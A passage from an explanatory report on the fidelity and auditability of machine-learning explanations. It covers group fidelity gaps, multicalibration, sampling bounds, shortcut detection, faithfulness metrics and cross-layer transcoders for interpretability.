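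Several papers from 2026 measure other differences between groups:

- Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, measure how stable explanations are for each group, and train models to reduce the difference while also keeping them accurate and their outcomes fair.
- *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model justify a decision and then justify the opposite one, and measures how much the text changes for each group.
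- *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares the words that an explanation highlights with the reasons that people give. A model trained to match those reasons, and to hide demographic information, had a smaller gap between groups than two standard models.

None of these measures would show whether an explanation describes the black box accurately. A stable explanation can be consistently wrong, and one that matches human reasons may hide that the model's output depends on other factors.

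### What causes the gaps

A common theory is that the errors fall on minority groups because the training data contain few examples of them. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that models therefore learn less regular patterns for these groups and so are harder to approximate for them. It adds that LIME, which approximates strongly non-linear models poorly, is less accurate for minority groups whose cases lie where the model is most complex.

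Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested four possible causes separately. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, trained neural networks and logistic regressions on them, and explained the predictions with LIME. The largest mean accuracy gaps for a neural network were:

| Cause | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| The outcome follows a different rule in each group | 27.6 |
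| The training data leave out part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| One group is small in the training data | 1.6 |
| The data leave out a relevant variable | 1.6 |

Group size mattered little. For networks that did not use group membership, the gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% of the training data or half. But both groups followed the same rule in that simulation, so the network could learn about the small group from the large one. A small group with its own rule might do worse.

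The 27.6-point gap arose when a higher value of one input made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. It appears to come from the network that did not use group membership as an input. When group membership was included, the gap was 5.9 points. The other inputs almost revealed a person's group, so the first network could still learn each group's rule, but probably only as a sharply curved function that a straight line fits badly. The logistic regressions, which can't learn such a function, had gaps of at most about half a point. Removing sex or race from a model may therefore make its explanations less even across groups.

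In the Adult data, by contrast, the gap was slightly smaller without sex as an input. With neural networks, LIME's accuracy gap between men and women was about 7 to 8 points, roughly a third of what Balagopalan and colleagues had found with the same data and explanation method. The two teams used different networks and LIME settings, so this is further evidence that a gap measured on one system is a poor guide to the gap on another.

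Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gaps arise because the inputs reveal group membership. In all four datasets, a model could predict a person's group from the other features much better than chance. They then reduced the intensive-care data to ten features that carried almost no information about sex. The global surrogates' accuracy gaps shrank to between 0 and 0.6 points, although the AUROC gap for trees was still as high as 6.6. The same approach did not work on the law-school data because, with the remaining features, every model gave all students the same prediction.

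### How unequal errors distort judgements about fairness

People often use an explanation to judge whether a black box is fair. One standard measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, which is the average prediction for one group minus the average prediction for the other. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explanation E misstates the black box B's gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors:

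gap(E) − gap(B) = average of (E − B) in group 1 − average of (E − B) in group 0

To prove it, write each output of E as B's output plus an error, and average within each group.

The errors in this formula have signs, so they can cancel out. Suppose a black box approves half of the men and half of the women, and an explanation is wrong about 10% of each group. If it wrongly approves 10% of the men and wrongly rejects 10% of the women, it shows approval rates of 60% and 40%. The black box then looks heavily biased even though it approves both groups at the same rate and the fidelity gap is zero. Now suppose the explanation is wrong about 30% of the women and none of the men. If it wrongly approves as many women as it wrongly rejects, it shows the correct approval rates despite a fidelity gap of 30 points. An auditor who wants to judge fairness from an explanation has to compare the groups'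 average signed errors, not only their fidelity.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated the effect of fidelity gaps on decisions. An imaginary law-school admissions officer sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, together with an explanation. The officer's chance of deciding correctly depends on both:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | 92.8% | 90% |
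| Black box is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions. The team estimates that more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year (about a third of one percent) would get a wrong decision because of the gap. The effect is small because explanations matter little under the table's assumptions. If the black box is right nine times in ten, a good explanation makes the officer only about 2 percentage points more accurate than a poor one.

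Even this estimate is weakly supported. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews, and the team chose the figures for poor explanations because they seemed reasonable. Only experiments with real decision-makers could show how large the effect is.

### Retraining the explanation or the black box

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to shrink the gaps by changing how they trained the explanations. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate once, finds the altered copies it gets wrong, gives those more weight and fits it again. This method works without group labels, which the altered copies don't have. With neural networks it reduced the AUROC gaps on three datasets but not on the recidivism data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For trees they repeated the records of smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This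 mostly made no significant difference, and for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data it made the gap considerably larger. That fits the finding that group size is not the main cause.

They also retrained two of the neural networks to make their predictions fairer. The tree's accuracy gap on the law-school data fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUROC gap rose slightly, to 7.0. Retraining the law-school network to give all races nearly equal average predictions made it predict that over 99% of students would pass. An explanation can easily match such a model for every group because the model predicts the same outcome for almost everyone.

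### Correcting errors over a long list of groups

A more systematic repair comes from research on fair prediction. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which makes a predictor reliable for every group on a list fixed in advance. The groups may overlap, and the list can be very long. The method was meant for predicting real outcomes, such as whether someone repays a mortgage, but it should also work for surrogates if the black box's output takes the place of the outcome. A simple version would go like this:

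1. Choose a list of groups and a tolerance, such as 0.05.
2. For each group, calculate the average of E(x) − B(x).
3. If the average for some group is further from zero than the tolerance, subtract it from E's output for everyone in that group.
4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a black box gives women over 60 an average approval score of 0.7 and a surrogate gives them 0.5. The correction adds 0.2 to the surrogate's score for each of them. This may make the surrogate's average wrong for another group, such as homeowners, which then needs its own correction. The process still has to end, because removing an average error d from a group with a share p of all cases lowers the overall mean squared error by p · d². For scores between 0 and 1, that error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0. If every group contains at least 10% of cases and each correction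 removes an average error of at least 0.05, there can be at most 1/(0.1 × 0.05²) = 4,000 corrections.

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) calls this weaker guarantee multiaccuracy, meaning that the predictor is right on average for each group. Full multicalibration also requires the predictor to be right on average among the members of each group who receive the same score. Multiaccuracy is enough for judging demographic parity. If the explanation's average error is at most 0.05 for each of two groups, its estimate of the gap between them is off by at most 0.1.

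Neither guarantee ensures high fidelity. If a black box approves half of a group, a surrogate that gives every member a score of 0.5 has an average error of zero, but it doesn't show which members are approved. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem with predicting outcomes. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average score, which would harm those who would repay. They propose adding narrower groups to the list, such as the qualified members of that community.

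Requiring equal fidelity for all groups is not always a good goal. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that a predictor can be calibrated on arbitrary subgroups without becoming less useful, but that making it equally useful for all subgroups sacrifices calibration. If a black box follows a simple rule for men and a complicated one for women, the easiest way to equalize fidelity is to make the explanation less accurate for men. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation with the highest fidelity for the group it fits worst.

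The corrections also make the surrogate harder to read. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the corrected predictor that grows in proportion to 1/(α⁴γ), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving the tolerance raises this limit sixteenfold. A computer can still evaluate the corrected predictor quickly, but a ten-line decision tree with hundreds of corrections is no longer a simple explanation. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) states that full multicalibration needs a lot of data and computation, and is infeasible in practice for predictions with more than a few possible classes.

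### Why no method can cover every group

A group can consist of a single person, so an explanation whose average error is zero for every possible group must match the black box on every input. By Rao's theorem, such an explanation could not be much simpler than the black box. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly conclude that protecting every subpopulation would essentially require predicting outcomes perfectly, which nobody can learn to do from a small sample.

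They therefore limit the list to large groups that a simple calculation can identify, such as people who share up to four characteristics. On a questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions, one to four answers define 87,440 groups. That many groups is manageable because the limit they prove on the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But any collection of the roughly one million possible sets of answers is also a group, and listing them all would make the limit about 64,000 times as large.

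Passing the checks guarantees nothing about a group that is not on the list. Suppose every combination of answers is equally common, and a surrogate's scores are too high for people with an even number of yes answers to the first five questions and too low by the same amount for everyone else. The errors cancel out in each of the 87,440 listed groups, so the surrogate passes every check. But people who answered yes to all five questions are not a listed group, and all their scores are too low.

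## Can the errors be found without already understanding the model?

People can find many of an explanation's errors, though not all, without understanding how the black box works, because anyone who can run it on a case can see its output. Rudin's claim that people cannot know whether an explanation is correct suggests a circular problem, since finding the errors requires knowing what the black box does. That knowledge was supposed to come from the explanation, but some of it can come from running the black box.

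### Counting disagreements

The simplest check is to draw cases at random, run the black box and the explanation on each, and count the disagreements. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists 34 works that compare outputs this way. Some measure agreement separately for each output. This matters when one output is rare, because if a lender's model approves most applicants, an explanation that always predicts approval will match it most of the time.

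Suppose an explanation and its model agree on all n randomly chosen cases. If the true disagreement rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 5% when e = 3/n. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 cases and 0.1% after 3,000. The calculation uses only outputs, so it is the same for a three-line rule and a neural network with billions of weights.

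If there are some disagreements, the analyst can estimate their rate. To measure a fidelity near 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 cases.

Checking a surrogate tree's prediction for a single applicant requires no sampling. If the tree predicts approval and the black box has denied the loan, the loan officer can see at once that the tree is wrong about that applicant.

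Random checks can be used to estimate how often an explanation's outputs are wrong without already understanding the model. They don't give certainty, because even if n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero. But few decisions in medicine or lending are made with certainty.

### Small groups, unnamed groups and new populations

Average fidelity is weak evidence of fidelity for a small group, and measuring fidelity for a group takes about 138 of its members. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group, the analyst has to draw about 138,000 people at random to find that many. A computer can run most models that many times, but there may not be that many real cases. ProPublica's records from Broward County cover just over 7,000 people, so such a group would have about seven members. Finding enough members is much easier if the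 analyst can pick them out directly, as when a lender searches its files for applicants over 80. Audits that compare named groups, such as men and women, can do this.

A group that nobody has thought of is harder to check. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a group's description can require a yes, require a no, or allow either for each attribute, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible descriptions. Testing each one at the usual 5% level could produce about 174 million false alarms. Stricter tests avoid this and need only about seven times as many members per group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that doesn't assume fidelity is near 90%, 738 members are enough to measure fidelity in one group to within 5 percentage points, and about 5,100 members of each group are enough to measure it in all 3.5 billion at once. But most of the groups are tiny. If the attributes are independent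 and evenly split, a group defined by all 20 of them contains about one person in a million, and finding 5,100 members would take more than 5 billion people.

Fidelity can also change when the population does. If an explanation has 40% fidelity for a tenth of a lender's applicants and about 96% for the rest, its overall fidelity is 90%. If the lender then enters a market where the low-fidelity group makes up 30% of applicants, overall fidelity falls to 79%, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

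Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, found a similar effect in census data. They measured consistency, which is the chance that two people with the same explanation also have the same prediction. They divided the records into two populations with different shares of high earners, and all four explanation methods they tested had different consistency in each. Anchors was the most consistent method in one population, at 93%, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 89%. They advise against using an explanation method without checking it on the people it will be applied to. A few hundred new cases are enough to check average consistency, but someone has to repeat the check whenever the population changes.

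### Testing on the wrong cases

Analysts often test a local surrogate on the same kind of altered copies they used to fit it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* describes two ways this can mislead them.

In one experiment, surrogates explained a small black-box neural network with two inputs at 50 points where its output was close to 50%. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Compared with always guessing the network's average output, the surrogates reduced the squared error by 74% over the whole neighbourhood but by only 26% close to the point. The copies were spread so widely that only about 4% of them landed close to the point, so the errors there hardly affected the overall score. These points were difficult because a network's output often changes quickly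 near 50%, but they correspond to the borderline applicants who are most likely to ask for an explanation.

The other experiment added random noise to five numbers in census records, including age, working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the altered copies were physically impossible, probably because most people have no capital gains or losses. Noise makes each of these zeros negative half the time, so about three quarters of such copies have at least one impossible value. Noise that preserved the correlations between the numbers produced no fewer impossible copies. A fidelity score based on these copies mostly measures how well the explanation matches the model for people who could not exist.

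### Searching for disagreements

An analyst who can run the black box can use a readable surrogate to decide where to look for disagreements, instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. If the surrogate switches from denial to approval at age 25, the analyst can run the black box on otherwise identical applicants aged 23 to 27 and see whether it switches there too. A search program can also alter a case step by step to make the two outputs differ more. Every disagreement found this way proves an error, but finding none proves much less. These searches also can't estimate how often the two models disagree, because the cases are not a random sample.

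Slice discovery looks for whole groups with many errors, without a list of groups to start from. Applied to an explanation, it could work like this:

1. Run the black box and the explanation on 20,000 past applicants and mark the disagreements.
2. Use half of the applicants to train a small decision tree that predicts the marks. Suppose that one branch of the tree, self-employed people under 30, contains 200 applicants and 80 disagreements.
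3. Count the disagreements for self-employed people under 30 in the other half. If the rate is again about 40%, the group is very unlikely to be a product of chance.

This doesn't require understanding the black box, but the method can find only groups that the tree can describe and that have enough members in the sample. For example, it would probably miss a group made up of people who answered yes to an even number of five questions, because a tree is normally built one question at a time and no single answer makes a disagreement more likely.

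Another approach is to build the surrogate so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, do this for decision trees. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the black box in at most a share ε of cases. They prove that this holds for a tree with at most k errors on its m training cases if m is at least k/ε and

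m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

where |H| is the number of trees that the procedure could have produced. For trees with three questions, no training errors, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives 124 cases. Most of that number comes from |H|, because the guarantee has to cover every tree that might have fitted the data. It is cheaper to finish the tree first and then test it on new cases. Eleven new cases without a disagreement give the same guarantee, since 0.8¹¹ is less than 0.1.

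The method was tested on four language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. The most common rule in the resulting trees was that nurses are female. However, there were only 360 possible sentences, so running them all would have given the exact fidelity. The guarantee is also an average over all sentences. Each of the eight occupations appears in 45 sentences, or 12.5% of the total, so a tree could be wrong about every sentence on singers and still meet the 20% error limit.

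### When the auditor has only recorded decisions

All these methods require running the black box on chosen cases, which the people with the most reason to distrust an explanation often can't do. A group of rejected applicants, for example, could pool the decisions and explanations its members received, but would have no other evidence.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much such a group could learn. In their set-up, each person's explanation consists of a region and a simple rule that should match the black box inside it. The region might be applicants with an income between $30,000 and $40,000 and less than two years of credit history, and the rule might be "deny". They define four quantities:

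- The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the black box differ.
- The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor chooses.
- The local mass of an explanation is the share of the population inside its region.
- The locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

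Unlike an average, the limit γ distinguishes a company that gives a few people terrible explanations from one that gives everyone mediocre ones. The size of the region matters because a company could always get a local loss of zero by drawing the region around a single applicant. The explanation would then contain no information beyond the decision itself.

The auditor receives n randomly chosen people with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate the explainability loss. Checking one person's explanation takes other people from the same region. If the region contains one person in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 people will have about one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

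n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The proof constructs cases where, with too few people per region, the data look the same whether half of the explanations are bad or noticeably more than half are.

They also give a method that works when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the pool in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about

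1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

people, where ε₁ is the tolerance on γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the final estimate. The number again grows with 1/λ, so the two results match in that respect. Even large regions can require a lot of data. If every region contains a tenth of the population and both γ and ε₁ are 0.1, the second term is 100,000.

### How small the regions can get

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that accurate explanations may need tiny regions, using data that lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different sizes. The black box outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. An explanation is a ball around a point and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat surface. A large ball contains parts of all three spheres, and because the spheres are curved, no flat surface separates the yes points from the no points. They prove that for any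 point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of inputs.

That limit is 1 in 3 with two inputs, 1 in 81 with five, and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20. An auditor of a model with 20 inputs could therefore need on the order of a billion people. This figure is only a rough illustration, because the two theorems cover different explanations. The lower bound on n applies to box-shaped regions in which the rule always gives the same output, while the spheres result applies to balls with linear rules. Both theorems also describe worst cases, with models or data chosen to be difficult.

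Explanations of predictions on real loan or census data can be much easier to check. In one of Dasgupta and colleagues' examples, a model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned at most $50,000. The explanation from Anchors was that he had no more than a high-school education, no capital gains, and a value below 116,736 for a weight that the census assigns to each record. In the test data, 1,690 people met these conditions, and the model made the same prediction for 1,655 of them (98%). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that Anchors can give explanations that an auditor can check when the data are tables with few columns, but they expect the regions that the explanations cover to be extremely small for images.

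An auditor may also be unable to check explanations because they vary too much. Measuring consistency takes at least two cases with the same explanation, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish perfect consistency from 50%. They tested this with a method that explained each film review by highlighting all of its words. The method is perfectly consistent by definition, but its estimated consistency was zero. In another test, they used a decision tree with 2,048 branches as its own explanation, so its true consistency was 100%. It took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 90%.

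Some popular explanations don't state the region where they are supposed to hold, so nobody can count their errors within it. LIME's linear model is meant to hold for people similar to the one whose case is being explained, but a list of its weights doesn't show how similar they must be. SHAP values don't correspond to any particular region or rule, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's results don't cover them.

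### What more access changes

The lower bound applies only when the auditor sees nothing but randomly sampled decisions. An auditor who can run the black box can make up 300 applicants inside a region and compare its outputs with the explanation's. If the applicants are realistic and there are no disagreements, the local loss is probably below 1%, whether the region contains a tenth of the population or a billionth. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend an independent auditor with more access to the model.

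*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who can choose the cases and wants to know whether a model uses a certain feature, such as an applicant's postcode. The basic method is to test random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If the two applicants in any pair get different decisions, the model uses the feature. If the feature affects a share ε of pairs, it takes about (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) pairs to keep the chance of missing it to at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 pairs, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

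Explanations can make this audit much faster. Suppose a lender uses a linear model and, for any applicant, provides the closest possible applicant who would get the opposite decision. The shortest path across the model's flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so the two applicants differ in every feature with a nonzero weight and in no others. If their postcodes match, the model doesn't use postcode, so one query is enough to check. Other explanations help less. In the worst case, Anchors explanations of a linear model give the auditor no information beyond the decisions, although they did reduce the number of queries needed in experiments on real data.

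These results assume that the auditor already knows what type of model the lender uses and that the lender answers truthfully. The answers may not be truthful, because a company that controls both the model and its explanations can make the explanations misleading.

### Errors about reasons

An analyst can check an explanation's outputs by comparing them with the black box's outputs, but has nothing similar for checking the reasons it gives. If an explanation of an X-ray model highlights a patch of bone, the black box doesn't provide a correct highlight for comparison. Researchers who want to test such explanations usually build a model with a particular known fault, so that they know what a correct explanation should show.

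In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to train models to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest patients, so that a model could learn to recognize the tag instead of the bones. Their other shortcuts were a stripe pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to a new image changed its prediction to the class linked to that shortcut more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

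Four of the explanation methods they tested produce maps of the pixels that matter most. When a faulty model saw a tagged hand X-ray, the maps did highlight the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map, which would highlight only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score below 0.1 and anything above 0.75 is high. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For dogs, the similarities were:

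| Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A highlighted tag in these maps gave almost no information about whether the model used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

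The team also considered a tester who doesn't know about the shortcut and only examines images without it. They compared the maps from faulty and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. The evidence for this is mixed, because the faulty model's maps did look different for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a tester would usually have no normal model for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

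With another method, TCAV, the user chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", provides examples of it, and measures how much the model's output depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them. It did not detect the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The median ratings for the faulty model were:

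| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the model. Some of the caution was misplaced, because showing influential training images to people without a warning also lowered the rating of the normal model from 4 to 3.

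This evidence comes from image models with artificial shortcuts, and other results are more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some explanations may. Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME to find a real shortcut, the atheism classifier's reliance on header words such as "Posting". These words were visible in the posts, and anyone could see that they were irrelevant. The shortcut was also easy to confirm by deleting a word and rerunning the classifier to see whether the output changed.

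### Explanations that look right

People tend to accept an explanation if it points to sensible evidence, but a faulty model can have a sensible-looking explanation. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained models to recognize clothing on unrelated backgrounds, with a coloured patch, the type of background or a colour tint as a shortcut. They then tried several ways of training the models to use the clothing instead.

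Some of the training methods rewarded a model for explanations that highlighted the clothing. These methods raised the explanations' agreement with the clothing's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. So the explanations could improve a lot while the model's behaviour hardly changed. The team could detect this because they had made the images themselves and could test the models with only the clothing or only the shortcut visible.

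### Do faithfulness measures work?

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of explanation quality that don't need an answer key. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested six of them by damaging explanations on purpose. An explanation in their study gives the effect of each value of each feature, such as how much being 20 or 60 years old raises a risk score. They damaged it either by adding random noise to the effects or by shuffling them, so that the effect of being 20 might end up at age 60. A good measure should rate the original above the damaged version. They report how often each measure did so, averaged over 13 datasets:

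| Measure | Some noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features with their average values and checks whether the model's output changes most when the replaced features are the ones the explanation rates as important. Infidelity makes small random changes to the features and compares the change in the model's output with the change the explanation predicts. The shuffled version of the explanation got the better infidelity score about two thirds of the time, perhaps because shuffling keeps the overall size of the effects. Sparseness and complexity measure only whether an explanation concentrates on a few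 features. Noise improved both scores because it tends to exaggerate some features. Selbæk and Hammer stress that these two do not measure faithfulness, but a user who sees them listed with the others might easily assume that a better score means a more accurate explanation.

The second row is their own measure, which adds up the effects in the explanation to predict the black box's output for new cases, then checks the predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. After shuffling, both scores fell below zero.

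A measure that passes this test can detect damage to an explanation, but passing doesn't prove that the undamaged explanation was right. Max-sensitivity measures only stability. Noise makes an explanation less stable, so max-sensitivity can detect it, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Checking rebuilt predictions tests only outputs, so it could miss a surrogate that gets the right scores by using group membership in place of age.

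### Why the measures disagree

Two reasonable measures can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for infidelity and two other common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures whether the stated reasons are enough by themselves to produce the output, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes without them.

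Take an invented model that gives every applicant a 10% chance of default. It adds 50 points if the applicant has a recent late payment or several bad accounts (or both), and 30 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems gets 90%. Suppose the lender can name only one reason:

| Stated reason | Risk with only this problem | Risk without this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 60% | 90% |
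| Short history | 40% | 60% |

Sufficiency ranks the late payment higher because it comes closer to producing the 90% by itself. Comprehensiveness ranks the short history higher because removing the late payment changes nothing while the bad accounts remain. Both measures are correct about the model. "The late payment was the reason" could mean that it was enough to raise the risk a lot, or that the risk would have been lower without it, and only the first is true.

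Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is therefore incompletely defined until someone specifies what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, which would divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the applicant's features. In the example, compared with someone who has none of the three problems, the short history would get 30 points and the other two problems 25 each. The notice would list the short history first, even though the late payment and the bad accounts together raise the risk by 50 points. That may suit an applicant who wants to know which single change would help, but not one who wants to know what kind of behaviour the lender penalizes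 most.

Once the lender chooses what a reason means, anyone who can run the model can easily check it. For example, one query shows whether "Without the short history, your risk would have been 60%" is true.

### Where the circle holds

An auditor cannot check some statements about a model by querying it, however many queries they make. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models with the same output for every input must share it. An auditor can test whether a postcode can change a decision, but not which steps the model goes through. For example, one program can double a number by multiplying it by two and another by adding it to itself, and an auditor can only tell them apart by examining how they work.

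A complete list of an explanation's errors is a different problem, and here Rudin's circle is real. Suppose the black box B and the explanation E both answer yes or no, and D is the set of all inputs on which they disagree. Anyone who has E and D can reproduce B exactly, by taking E's answer and reversing it for inputs in D. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something, this means that

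K(D) ≥ K(B) − K(E) − a small overhead for combining the two programs.

A complex model cannot have both a simple explanation and a simple description of all the cases where that explanation fails. If the shortest program for the black box is a million bits long and the explanation is 10,000 bits, a full description of where the explanation fails needs about 990,000 bits. For the same reason, no practical amount of testing can rule out an undiscovered group or shortcut for which the explanation of a complex model is wrong.

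This limit doesn't apply to partial knowledge of the errors, which can fit in a short sentence such as "A third of the errors concern self-employed people under 30." A lender can discover this, confirm it on new cases and warn its staff without understanding the model. It can also measure the explanation's fidelity for any large group it can name, test the effect of any feature it suspects, and check the explanation for an individual applicant. A defendant like Loomis can do none of this, because he has only his own scores and can't run COMPAS on anyone else. He can't find the errors because the model is secret, not because it is complex, and a court could fix that by letting an independent auditor run the model.

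## Does looking inside a neural network avoid the problem?

Looking inside a neural network avoids only part of the problem. People who can change a network's internal parts can test which computations produce an output, which they can't do by comparing outputs alone. But any explanation short enough to read still leaves out some of the computation. Researchers who do this work, called mechanistic interpretability, mostly study language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

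### From neurons to features

A language model processes text in layers, most of which have two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which calculates one number, called its activation, at each position. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to explain a network by describing what activates each neuron. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

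Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore replaced the neurons with units that are easier to describe, which they call features. The method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to copy what the MLPs do:

1. At each layer, the transcoder reads the same information as the MLP.
2. It calculates an activation for each of its features and sets the weak ones to zero. In their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, about 88 of 10 million features were active for a typical token.
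3. Each active feature adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the transcoder's copy of the MLP output at that layer and at every later one.
4. Training adjusts the features to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

Here y is an MLP's real output, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it, and the sum runs over all layers. The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up to get an explanation with fewer active features.

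People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The features active on this prompt form three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

### The replacement model and its error

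Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's copies produces a replacement model, a surrogate made of readable parts. Ameisen and colleagues ran it on varied texts, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The average error in the copied MLP outputs was 11.5%, and it was 21.7% for a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Errors in one layer distort the input to the next, so they grow from layer to layer. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives about 50% as the match for a full replacement. Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stays close to normal when transcoders replace only the late layers but drops when they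 replace every layer for the whole image.

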